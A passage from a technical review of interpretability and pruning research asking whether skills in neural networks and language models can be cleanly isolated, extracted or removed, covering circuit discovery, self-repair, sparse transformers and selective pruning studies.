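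This result is encouraging for separating skills, but it also shows why removing one is difficult. A developer who tested only a + b would conclude that the pruned network could no longer add, even though it still had a second working copy of addition. In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and their masks overlapped most in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the sharing of weights depended more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar the operations were. If that carries over to language models, translation and virology may share many weights, because both take in and produce text.

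The masks could also remove part of the wanted skill. On school-style mathematics problems, masks trained on easy problems lost accuracy on hard ones, although both followed the same rules. An extracted translator could fail in the same way if its calibration data contained only simple sentences.

In the experiment closest to extraction, researchers trained masks on nine of the ten classes in a set of small images. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but barely fell on the other nine. When aeroplanes were left out, the network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. The mask may have removed the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes, or it may have blocked the answer "aeroplane" while leaving much of the network's information about them in place. Training without aeroplanes gives the mask no penalty for ruling out that answer.

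In all these results, the search might have built the module it reported, which is the problem Ramanujan's work raises. The natural control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so any apparent module in it comes from the search. Only the difference between the search's results on the trained and random networks is evidence about the trained one.

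Csordás's team knew of earlier results on random networks and checked for the problem in another way. They applied each mask to only half of the layers and left the others whole. If the search had invented a new method for the task, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network on the double-addition task, and a smaller version behaved normally. Two searches for the same pair of image classes also produced masks that overlapped by 93%. These results are decent evidence that the masks mostly found existing mechanisms.

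Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did run the random-network control in *Break It Down*. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images or four sentences. In one version, three images showed a shape that was both inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke the rule. They then trained a mask to select a subnetwork that judged only "inside", and tested that subnetwork on cases that depended on "inside" and cases that depended on "touching". They also deleted the subnetwork and tested the rest of the network.

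The second test is more informative because the search never trains the part left behind. If that part can still judge "touching" but has become bad at "inside", the original network probably kept the two at least partly separate. The subnetwork's own results are weaker evidence. The search selects the subnetwork only for judging "inside", so it may well be better at "inside" than at "touching" even if the search built it from scratch.

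The results mostly had the expected pattern, though few networks divided the task perfectly. One image network seemed to compute "touching" in a small module and number across more of the network. Three of the results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those for the random networks used as a control, but the others did. For the language tasks, networks that started from pretrained weights were more consistently modular than networks trained from scratch, which is mildly encouraging for extraction. However, the language network was a very small BERT, and the skills were simple grammatical rules that the researchers had chosen in advance.

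### What carries over to extracted models

Most of this research concerns retention, or whether a subnetwork can still perform a task. It shows that a retention test is easy to pass and hard to interpret. A subnetwork can perform well because the original network had a module for the task, because later training taught it the task, or because the search for the mask did. A developer who wants to claim that the original network had such a module should run the same search, with the same amount of recovery training, on a random network and report both scores.

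Only the deletion tests by Csordás and Lepori give direct evidence about removing skills. They suggest that small networks often keep some skills separate enough that deleting one mostly spares another. But both teams chose the skills before looking for them, whereas the appeal of extraction is that nobody has to list the dangerous skills. They also measured how much worse the network became at a skill, which is a lower standard than showing that the network had lost the skill entirely.

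None of the studies deleted a skill and then tried to restore it. The nearest evidence is from Prasanna's "bad" subnetworks, which kept the parts of BERT that looked least useful for a task. After fine-tuning on that task, they scored an average of 15 points more than a random BERT of the same size. It may likewise be easier to teach an extracted model the skills its developer meant to remove than to teach them to a random model.

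## Do extracted circuits contain a whole skill and nothing else?

Retraining makes it hard to tell how much of a subnetwork's skill came from the original network. Researchers who study circuits avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and looking for the parts that a trained network already uses for one narrow behaviour. If a circuit contained a whole skill and nothing else, a developer could keep only that circuit, or remove it from the network if the skill were dangerous.

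### Finding a circuit

The search treats the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and the rows of neurons between them, and the edges carry the output of earlier nodes to later ones. Researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that require it and choose a measure of how well the model performs it. They then ablate nodes or edges and keep the ones whose ablation changes this measure.

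Ablating a node means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, which can disrupt later parts of the model that rely on the node's usual output. Mean ablation replaces it with the node's average output over a set of prompts. Activation patching, also called resample ablation, replaces it with the node's output on a different prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. Mean ablation and patching remove only what differs between the prompts and keep whatever they have in common.

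Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and dropping each edge that barely changes the result. It has to run the model again for every edge. Attribution patching is much cheaper because it estimates all the effects from a gradient:

effect ≈ (ã − a) · ∂F/∂a

Here a is a node's normal output, ã is its replacement and F is the measure of performance. This is the same kind of linear approximation as the pruning score Michaud's team used, and it can go wrong in the same way. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues instead treat the search as an optimisation problem and learn a mask over the edges. This mask needs the same controls as other learned masks.

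### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, found in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

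Working back from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads. Its main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred and pass on the position of the first "John".
2. Other heads use this information to steer the last group away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

When Wang's team mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell only to 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. But they left all the MLP layers running, and the model could not do the task without those after the first layer. The MLP layers together hold about twice as many weights as all the attention heads, so deleting the 118 heads outside the circuit would still leave about four fifths of GPT-2 small's weights.

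### Testing whether a circuit is the right one

Wang's team proposed three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, F the average logit difference, and C∖K the circuit without a set of nodes K.

- A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is complete if it also behaves like the model when both lose the same parts. For every K inside C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
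- It is minimal if every node v matters in some situation. There should be a K for which removing v as well changes F(C∖K) noticeably.

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit retains a skill, while completeness matters more for removing the skill from the model. If a model has two separate copies of a skill, as Csordás's networks had for addition, a circuit containing only one copy can be faithful but not complete. When K, the set of removed parts, is that entire copy, the circuit has nothing left, but the model can still use the other copy.

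The GPT-2 circuit did well on faithfulness and passably on minimality, since every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference in some test. It seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the full model's score. A simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the researchers could not have chosen between the two on faithfulness alone.

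*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. After the circuit is removed, the remaining network's score should be unrelated to the full model's. Each edge in the circuit should also matter more than edges added at random.

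Two circuits in tiny transformers compiled from written programs passed all three tests, as they should. Of four circuits found in trained models, none passed the first test, and only one, which continues repeated sequences in a toy transformer, passed the second. The name circuit and another GPT-2 circuit, which chooses a year later than a given one, failed all three. Shi's team could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit and half from the year circuit without making them less faithful.

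These tests are strict, and a circuit that fails them can still be informative. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they are not arbitrary selections. But the second test is the one that matters for removing a skill, and the name circuit failed it, so the rest of GPT-2 still held information about the task.

### The ablation is part of the result

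The 87% score also depends on how Wang's team ablated the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They retested the name circuit, varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they replaced the ablated values with averages or with outputs from other prompts, and whether they ablated at every token position. Depending on these choices, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit preferred the wrong name, to above 100%. The version closest to the circuit's original description had a median well over 100%. Scores also varied a lot between prompts, so a circuit can have a good average score and still match the full model poorly on many prompts.

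Miller and colleagues use a compiled model that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x" to explain the problem. One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit needs the edge. Patching from another prompt inserts the same positions, so the edge appears unnecessary. Both results are correct, but they describe circuits for different tasks, and only the zero-ablation task includes working out the positions. A developer who deletes an edge has no values from another prompt to replace it, so the zero-ablation result is usually safer for extraction.

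An ablation can even supply the answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences such as "Mary was happy" before the part of the prompt where John hands over the drink. Both names then appear more than once, so a method that rules out repeated names should fail.

| Times the right name appears | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
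|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. In the original prompts, only the second "John" had mattered for the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit included only that input to them. The ablation blocked the inputs from "Mary" and left "John" as the only name for the circuit to suppress. The new circuits that Nainani's team found on the longer prompts contained all the old heads and most of the old edges. This suggests that GPT-2 reuses the same parts, although the original circuit's high scores are not evidence of that.

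### Self-repair

Wang's team expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. This effect, in which later parts of a network make up for ablated ones, is called self-repair.

Wang's team suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that attention layers compensated for one another even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this self-repair on ordinary text and found it across model sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers. The repair was usually partial.

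This is a serious problem for methods that, like the pruning score, rate parts one at a time in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no measurements of this kind can distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They instead measure the effect of ablating each head u twice, before and after removing the main heads S, and rank the heads by the increase:

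score(u) = effect of u without S − effect of u with S

Their method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads in GPT-2, on a measure where 1 means every backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Adding the heads their method found to the circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half the gap remained. Their method also has to start from a known set of main heads, which a developer worried about unknown dangerous skills would not have.

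"Dormant" may be the wrong word for some of these parts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they work against the main signal all the time, and that ablating the main part merely releases this opposition. They tested four models with seven to nine billion weights on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers turned this main signal down gradually, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its reverse (λ = −1), and measured how much each later part contributed to the right answer. A part that switched on only in an emergency should show a sudden jump. Instead, contributions mostly followed a straight line:

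contribution = own + γλ

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they helped more as the main signal weakened.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports corrections between layers on nearly all tokens, without any ablation. But constant opposition may not explain every case. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name circuit to two heads that normally push against the right answer, and found that the backup heads worked differently. Ahmad and colleagues still found the same straight-line pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in that circuit.

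On either account, a part's effect on a skill depends on which other parts are present. A neuron that makes a skill slightly worse in the full model may support that skill after pruning. Developers therefore need to test the finished extracted model to see whether a skill has been removed, because scores from the original model can be misleading.

### Transformers trained with few connections

Ordinary training does little to make a network keep its skills in separate, compact places. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to change that by training small transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could connect to only a few others, which made the network less likely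 to spread one concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask over very small parts of the model, such as single neurons or attention-head channels, with a penalty on the number of parts kept. They fixed every other part at its average output over the training data. They then compared sparse and dense models that predicted code about equally well. At the same task performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

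One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

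Gao and colleagues also deleted the circuits from the full models, which then did much worse at the tasks. More impressively, they used a circuit that tracks whether one list sits inside another to predict an error in the full model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how the whole model fails on new inputs is much better evidence for the circuit than a good score on the original prompts.

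This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating a whole skill and nothing else, but the separation is incomplete. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses nine of them. In the list circuit, six channels have 283 edges in total, although a simplified version of the circuit needs only four. These components presumably do other work. For more complex tasks, Gao's team found that concepts were still spread across several nodes that also served other purposes.

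Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, increasing sparsity produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team does not expect sparse models to match the abilities of frontier models. Dense models may also be less tangled than the comparison with sparse models implies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through the ordinary neurons of dense models and found that these neurons provided as sparse a basis as the learned features researchers often use instead.

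### Are the small circuits real?

A mask search can produce a circuit that the model never used, and this may have happened in weight-sparse models too. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, continuing a phrase with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

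Another of Drori's tests is closer to what an extracted model would face. His prompts named two people and required a pronoun for the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking only at the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. The full model did not rely on that shortcut, since it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the resulting circuit did well on the original examples, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts.

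Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. He used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones with around 100 nodes. His results show that a small, readable circuit with a good score can lack most of the skill it seems to contain, but given these caveats, they don't show that Gao's circuits are wrong.

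In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from single weights instead of tasks. Citing earlier work, they note that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A circuit shows only what a weight does for one task, so a developer who keeps the weight may also keep part of another skill.

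Researchers switched off one weight at a time, found where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Under the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model had a reliable rule, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

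Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the working weights in even the best model still had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since the rules were based only on nearby tokens. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. This evidence is too limited to certify that a set of weights serves only one skill.

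### From a circuit to a working model

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may not run as a standalone model. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences from the same template, so the replacements still carried information about the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next. An ordinary sentence has no template to average over. Activation patching is even further from extraction, because the full model has to process a second prompt to supply the missing outputs.

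Gao's method is better in this respect because it sets each deleted part to the same average value on every input, so a developer could store those values as constants and discard the parts of the model that produced them. But a developer who adapted an older circuit in this way would have to retest its retention, given how much the name circuit's score changed with the method of ablation.

The tests also require very little of a circuit. GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Much of the rest went to words other than the two names, which the logit difference ignores. A circuit could therefore score well by ranking "Mary" above "John", even if it ranked "the" above both. Gao's string circuit only chooses between two closing quotation marks and cannot write the string itself.

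A usable translator or programming assistant would need a vast number of such behaviours, on inputs that nobody has turned into templates. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large and complicated circuits. A developer could try to combine the circuits for every part of a job, but none of these studies did this or tested what else the combination could do. Each added circuit would bring in parts that other skills also use, so a combination large enough to be useful might keep many of the abilities it was meant to leave out.

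## How separable are capabilities in ordinary language models?

Circuits describe behaviours as small as choosing a pronoun, but an extracted model has to keep or lose skills as broad as programming. Several teams have tried to find or remove such broad skills in dense models, the ordinary language models that use all their weights for every token. Skills are separable to the extent that developers can remove one without harming another.

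Few researchers directly measure how separable capabilities are. *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that most methods for locating skills rely on a vague idea of separability without evaluating it. It describes a stricter measure, which takes a group of attention heads' contribution to one skill and subtracts their largest contribution to any other. Heads that help almost as much with maths as with programming would score close to zero.

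### Removing code and keeping text

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which compares how active each neuron is on two samples of text. D_forget represents the skill to remove, and D_retain represents everything the model should keep. The importance of neuron n for a dataset D is the average size of its activation z:

I(D, n) = (1/|D|) Σ_{d∈D} |z(d)|

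Each neuron's score is the ratio of its two importances:

score(n) = I(D_forget, n) / (I(D_retain, n) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. In the main experiments, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons (the neurons between the attention heads), then measured the damaged model's activations again to allow for self-repair. They repeated this 50 times, until no feed-forward neurons were left.

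The score reflects both the unwanted and the wanted skill, whereas Michaud's team scored neurons on the wanted task alone. But it measures how active a neuron is, not the effect of removing it, which may be why the method sometimes failed abruptly. Pochinkov and Schoots removed toxic comments from the output of Llama 2, a seven-billion-weight model, by deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward and attention neurons. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, barely changed, from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second cut of the same size, its MMLU score fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. The second cut apparently included a few neurons that the whole model depended on.

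For the main test, they removed the ability to predict computer code from four families of models, while trying to preserve the ability to predict general text. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tested, code accuracy had fallen by about 35% when text accuracy had fallen by 5%. Cutting code accuracy by 80% reduced text accuracy by 20%. The next table gives the largest gap between the drops in code and text accuracy for some smaller models, in percentage points.

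| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

An attention neuron here is one number in an attention head's output. Deleting whole heads worked worst. In a separate comparison with a slightly different measure of accuracy, heads gave a gap of only 15 to 19 points, while attention neurons gave 35 to 38. Attention therefore seems more general, and the feed-forward layers more specific to code. But Pythia shows no such difference. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest this is because Pythia was the only one of these model families trained without dropout. They had instead expected dropout to spread skills out and make them harder to separate. Their explanation is only a guess, because the models differ in other ways too.

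Unlike most pruning studies, these experiments measured both the lost skill and the kept one. They did not include a relearning test, which the researchers thought would be very informative but too expensive.

### What "70% separable" means

Early experiments with selective pruning measured the separability of code and text at roughly 65–75% in larger models and 45–65% in smaller ones. These percentages are not the share of the coding skill that can be removed cleanly.

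To calculate it, plot the model's accuracy on text against its accuracy on code, each as a fraction of its starting value, while pruning takes the model from intact to useless. If both skills decline together, the curve is a diagonal and the area A under it is ½. If all the code goes before any of the text, the area is 1. Separability is then

100 × |2A − 1|,

which is 0% for the diagonal and 100% for perfect separation. Suppose a model loses 80% of its code accuracy for 20% of its text accuracy, as OPT-6.7B did, and then declines in a straight line to nothing. The area is 0.8, so the model is "60% separable", although nobody could remove its coding ability without doing noticeable damage.

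The score also counts the whole curve, including the long stretch where the model is too damaged to use. Developers care mostly about the beginning, where the wanted skill is nearly intact. Next-token prediction is also only a rough proxy for a skill, since a small drop in average accuracy can mean that a program the model writes no longer runs.

How separable capabilities are depends heavily on which ones are chosen. When the task was to remove Python and keep other programming languages, the same score fell to 20–35% in larger models and 0–20% in smaller ones, where targeted pruning was sometimes hardly better than random pruning. By contrast, Pochinkov and Schoots found that an image model's ability to recognise birds was easy to separate from its ability to recognise everything else.

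Extraction requires the reverse, keeping the ability to code and removing other abilities. The early experiments managed this to a similar degree overall, but feed-forward pruning seemed to reach a limit, possibly because programs contain many comments in English. Pochinkov and Schoots also found that the best measure of importance changed when they reversed the task, and that some ways of pruning attention then did worse than random deletion. A method that works well for removing a skill may therefore work poorly for isolating it.

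### Losing a kind of text and keeping the knowledge

Pochinkov and Schoots also caution that a model that can no longer predict code may have lost its knowledge of programming, or only its ability to handle text that looks like code.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied a similar method to Mistral 7B in *Modularity in Transformers*. They deleted feed-forward neurons until accuracy on one type of text had fallen by a fifth, which usually took a few per cent of the neurons, and then tested the model on the other types and on exam questions from MMLU. Deleting neurons to reduce accuracy on biomedical papers also lowered scores in professional medicine, genetics, anatomy, clinical knowledge and college biology, so the pruning had affected knowledge and not just the style of scientific papers.

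In other cases, the effects matched the removed material less closely. Removing legal texts only modestly affected performance on professional law exam questions. Removing philosophy papers harmed the model's predictions of European Parliament proceedings more than removing the proceedings themselves did. After code was removed, the abstract algebra score rose to 118% of its original value, though this may just be noise.

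Both kinds of result raise concerns about the hospital's translator. The legal case suggests that a model could become bad at predicting virology papers and still answer questions about virology. The biomedical case suggests that when pruning does remove such knowledge, it may also remove much of the model's other medical knowledge.

Pochinkov and colleagues also checked how much of the pattern came from training. They repeated the selection on a copy of Mistral with random weights and found partly similar overlaps between the neurons selected for different types of text. Training reduced most of the extreme overlaps, but those between related texts, such as two collections of biomedical writing, persisted or grew. So a map of which neurons respond to which subject partly reflects differences between the texts, such as vocabulary, that would show up in any network.

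### Single weights

A neuron has thousands of weights, and some of them may serve a skill that the others do not. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, therefore looked for coding ability in individual weights. They scored each weight with a gradient estimate much like the one Michaud's team used. Then they zeroed the top 0.5% of weights for code, except those also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia text. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other weights of similar size in the same matrices.

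| Model | Weights set to zero | Programming | School maths | Common sense | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | Code | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | Code | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
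| | Code | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

The clearest evidence of specialisation in a dense model comes from an experiment that zeroed at most one weight in 200. The models had solved between 38% and 63% of the programming problems, and afterwards they solved none. Zeroing other weights of similar size did far less harm. The researchers scored the weights using code that excluded Python, but the programming test was in Python, so the weights matter for more than one language.

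The cut was far less precise than the programming column suggests. The larger Llama lost more than three quarters of its maths score, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text nearly doubled, even though the method had kept the weights that mattered most for such text. The programming test also can't distinguish a model that makes one mistake in every program from one that can't program at all, because a single wrong token can make a program fail and both models would score zero.

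Kum and colleagues then compressed or retrained the models, searched for the code weights again, and found a substantially different set. But zeroing the original set still destroyed the coding ability in almost every case, and most of the effect came from the weights found in both searches. This suggests a fairly stable core of code weights, plus many others that the method could as easily include or leave out.

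Finding different weights for two skills does not guarantee that the skills are separable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared the weights it identified for several capabilities, such as explaining and refusing harmful requests. For every pair of capabilities, the weights on both lists made up less than 3.3% of all the weights on either list. Pruning one capability could still affect another. The paper suggests that this is because a weight can contribute to refusal without being among the top-ranked weights for it. Testing whether skills are separable therefore requires deleting one and measuring the effect on the others, even when their lists barely overlap.

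### Directions

If features are spread over many neurons, as superposition implies, deleting neurons or weights may be the wrong operation altogether. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, leave the original weights in place and add a small learned correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The matrix B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 2, the correction depends on only two directions in the layer's input, and each direction can involve every neuron. Training reduces the gap between the log-probabilities of a right answer and a wrong one, such as "chat" and "chien" as the French for "cat". A penalty keeps the correction close to zero on general text.

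The researchers tried to remove 24 capabilities, one at a time, from a Llama model with about a billion weights. On average, accuracy on the target capability fell from 67.5% to 41.6%, while the score across a broad set of other tasks fell only from 0.497 to 0.472. Results varied widely between capabilities. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 100% to zero with no harm to perplexity, but accuracy on translation fell only from 82.5% to 57.5%, and spatial reasoning improved slightly. Removing "language generation" raised perplexity from 11 to 51, as expected, since everything a language model does depends on it.

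An arithmetic answer counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than one particular wrong answer, so a model that was only guessing should score about half. The score of zero therefore suggests that the edited model can still distinguish the two answers and now gives the wrong one a higher probability. In one of the paper's examples, it gives the wrong name a probability 22 percentage points higher than the right one. Fu and colleagues did not run a relearning test, which their method needs more than most because it adds a correction and deletes nothing.

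They also found that corrections with four or eight directions generally removed no more than corrections with two, and concluded that each capability occupies a small subspace of the model. The result shows that a small change is enough to disable many skills, but a small change can also disable a skill that is stored all over the network, much as a missing spark plug can stop an engine. The researchers say that the subspace they found need not be the only one or the smallest.

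### Maps of modules

Researchers chose the skill to study in all these experiments, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm instead in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They recorded how active every neuron in a Qwen2.5 model was on a varied set of prompts. The algorithm then sorted the neurons and prompts into paired groups, so that each group of neurons was especially active on its paired prompts. Its objective was the average activation within groups multiplied by a score that rewarded groups of similar size.

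The groups corresponded to recognisable skills. With ten modules, one was for algorithmic programming. With 20, programming was split into more specialised modules, including one for analysing and debugging code. A simple classifier using only the average activity of 15 or 20 modules could sort prompts into categories such as maths, translation and writing with about 82% accuracy. Ordinary clustering methods did nearly as well, at around 80%.

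The algorithm had to assign each neuron to exactly one group, so the groups could not overlap, regardless of the network's structure. Their separation is therefore not evidence that the model consists of separate modules. Yu and colleagues describe the one-group rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function. Their map shows where activity is concentrated, but they did not report testing separability by deleting a module and checking what the model lost or kept.

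Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) were more pessimistic in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They pruned Llama-family models separately for each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and recorded how much of each weight matrix survived. To link skills to matrices, they used ChatGPT to label the questions with the skills they required, such as planning or working memory. The matrices formed communities, each with its own mixture of skills, but related skills did not cluster in the same community.

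Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned only the matrices linked to a particular group of skills. These weights changed more than others did, but the model was not clearly more accurate than one in which they had fine-tuned the same number of random matrices. Fine-tuning the whole model worked best. This is decent evidence against large, self-contained modules. It is only weak evidence about smaller ones, because a single matrix in these models holds millions of weights and probably contributes to nearly everything the model does. The researchers did not test whether removing the matrices linked to a group of skills removed those skills.

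### What custom pruning leaves behind

Developers who prune a model for a particular job usually want it to be small and good at that job. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) took Qwen2.5 models already specialised in maths or code and ranked their feed-forward neurons by how much more active they were on the specialist task than on reading comprehension and conversation. Deleting the lowest-ranked neurons always did less harm than deleting random ones, and deleting the top 10% eliminated the specialist skill.

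This seems to conflict with the finding by Michaud's team that random pruning eventually matched guided pruning, but that match came after recovery training, while Siam and colleagues compared the two methods before any retraining. When they retrained the models pruned with guidance, much of the lost skill returned. The seven-billion-weight coding model had dropped from 85% to 43% after losing 35% of its feed-forward neurons, and two passes through about 7,000 examples raised it to 68%.

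The most ambitious attempt to cut a specialist out of a general model is Cus-Prun, the method of Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*. A user specifies a language, a domain and a task, for example Korean, law and summarising. For each of the three, the method finds the neurons whose removal changes a layer's output least across a sample of relevant documents. It then deletes

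N_language ∩ N_domain ∩ N_task,

the neurons that are irrelevant on all three counts. A neuron survives if it matters for Korean text on any subject, or for law in any language, or for summarising anything. This is a cautious rule for preserving a skill and a very permissive one for removing others.

Zhao and colleagues did measure other abilities, and they were pleased to find that these largely survived. In their harshest test, they also removed whole layers from Llama3-8B:

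| Share of weights removed | General knowledge (MMLU) | Specialist tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 59.7 |
| 25% | 51.9 | 53.3 |
| 35% | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| 45% | 48.4 | 50.6 |

The model kept 85% of its specialist score and 77% of its general score after nearly half its weights were removed. Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25%. Raising the share of weights removed from 25% to 45% lowered each score by about three points, so heavier pruning did not make the model much narrower. A version pruned for German also kept 85% of its general score, measured in English. This is good news for a company that wants a cheaper model, but it should discourage anyone who hoped pruning would also remove unwanted abilities.

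### Specialised or spread out?

One reading of this evidence is that dense models are partly specialised, with some neurons and weights mattering much more for one skill than for others. This explains why targeted deletion does more selective damage than random deletion, why deleting the same number of control weights left programming mostly intact, and why performance on biomedical papers and medical exams declines together. The other reading is that each skill is spread across most of the network and shares parts with many others. This explains why maths suffered when Kum's team removed code, why targeted fine-tuning did not beat random fine-tuning, and why general knowledge survived in Cus-Prun.

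The two are compatible, and both are probably true. Most of the evidence for specialisation shows that a skill needs certain parts, not that those parts contain the skill or could perform it alone. This distinction matters more for extraction than for unlearning. Making a model stop programming may only require breaking something that programming depends on, whereas making a model that does nothing except program requires finding everything programming depends on and discarding the rest. Cus-Prun's results suggest that the parts worth keeping would still support many other abilities.

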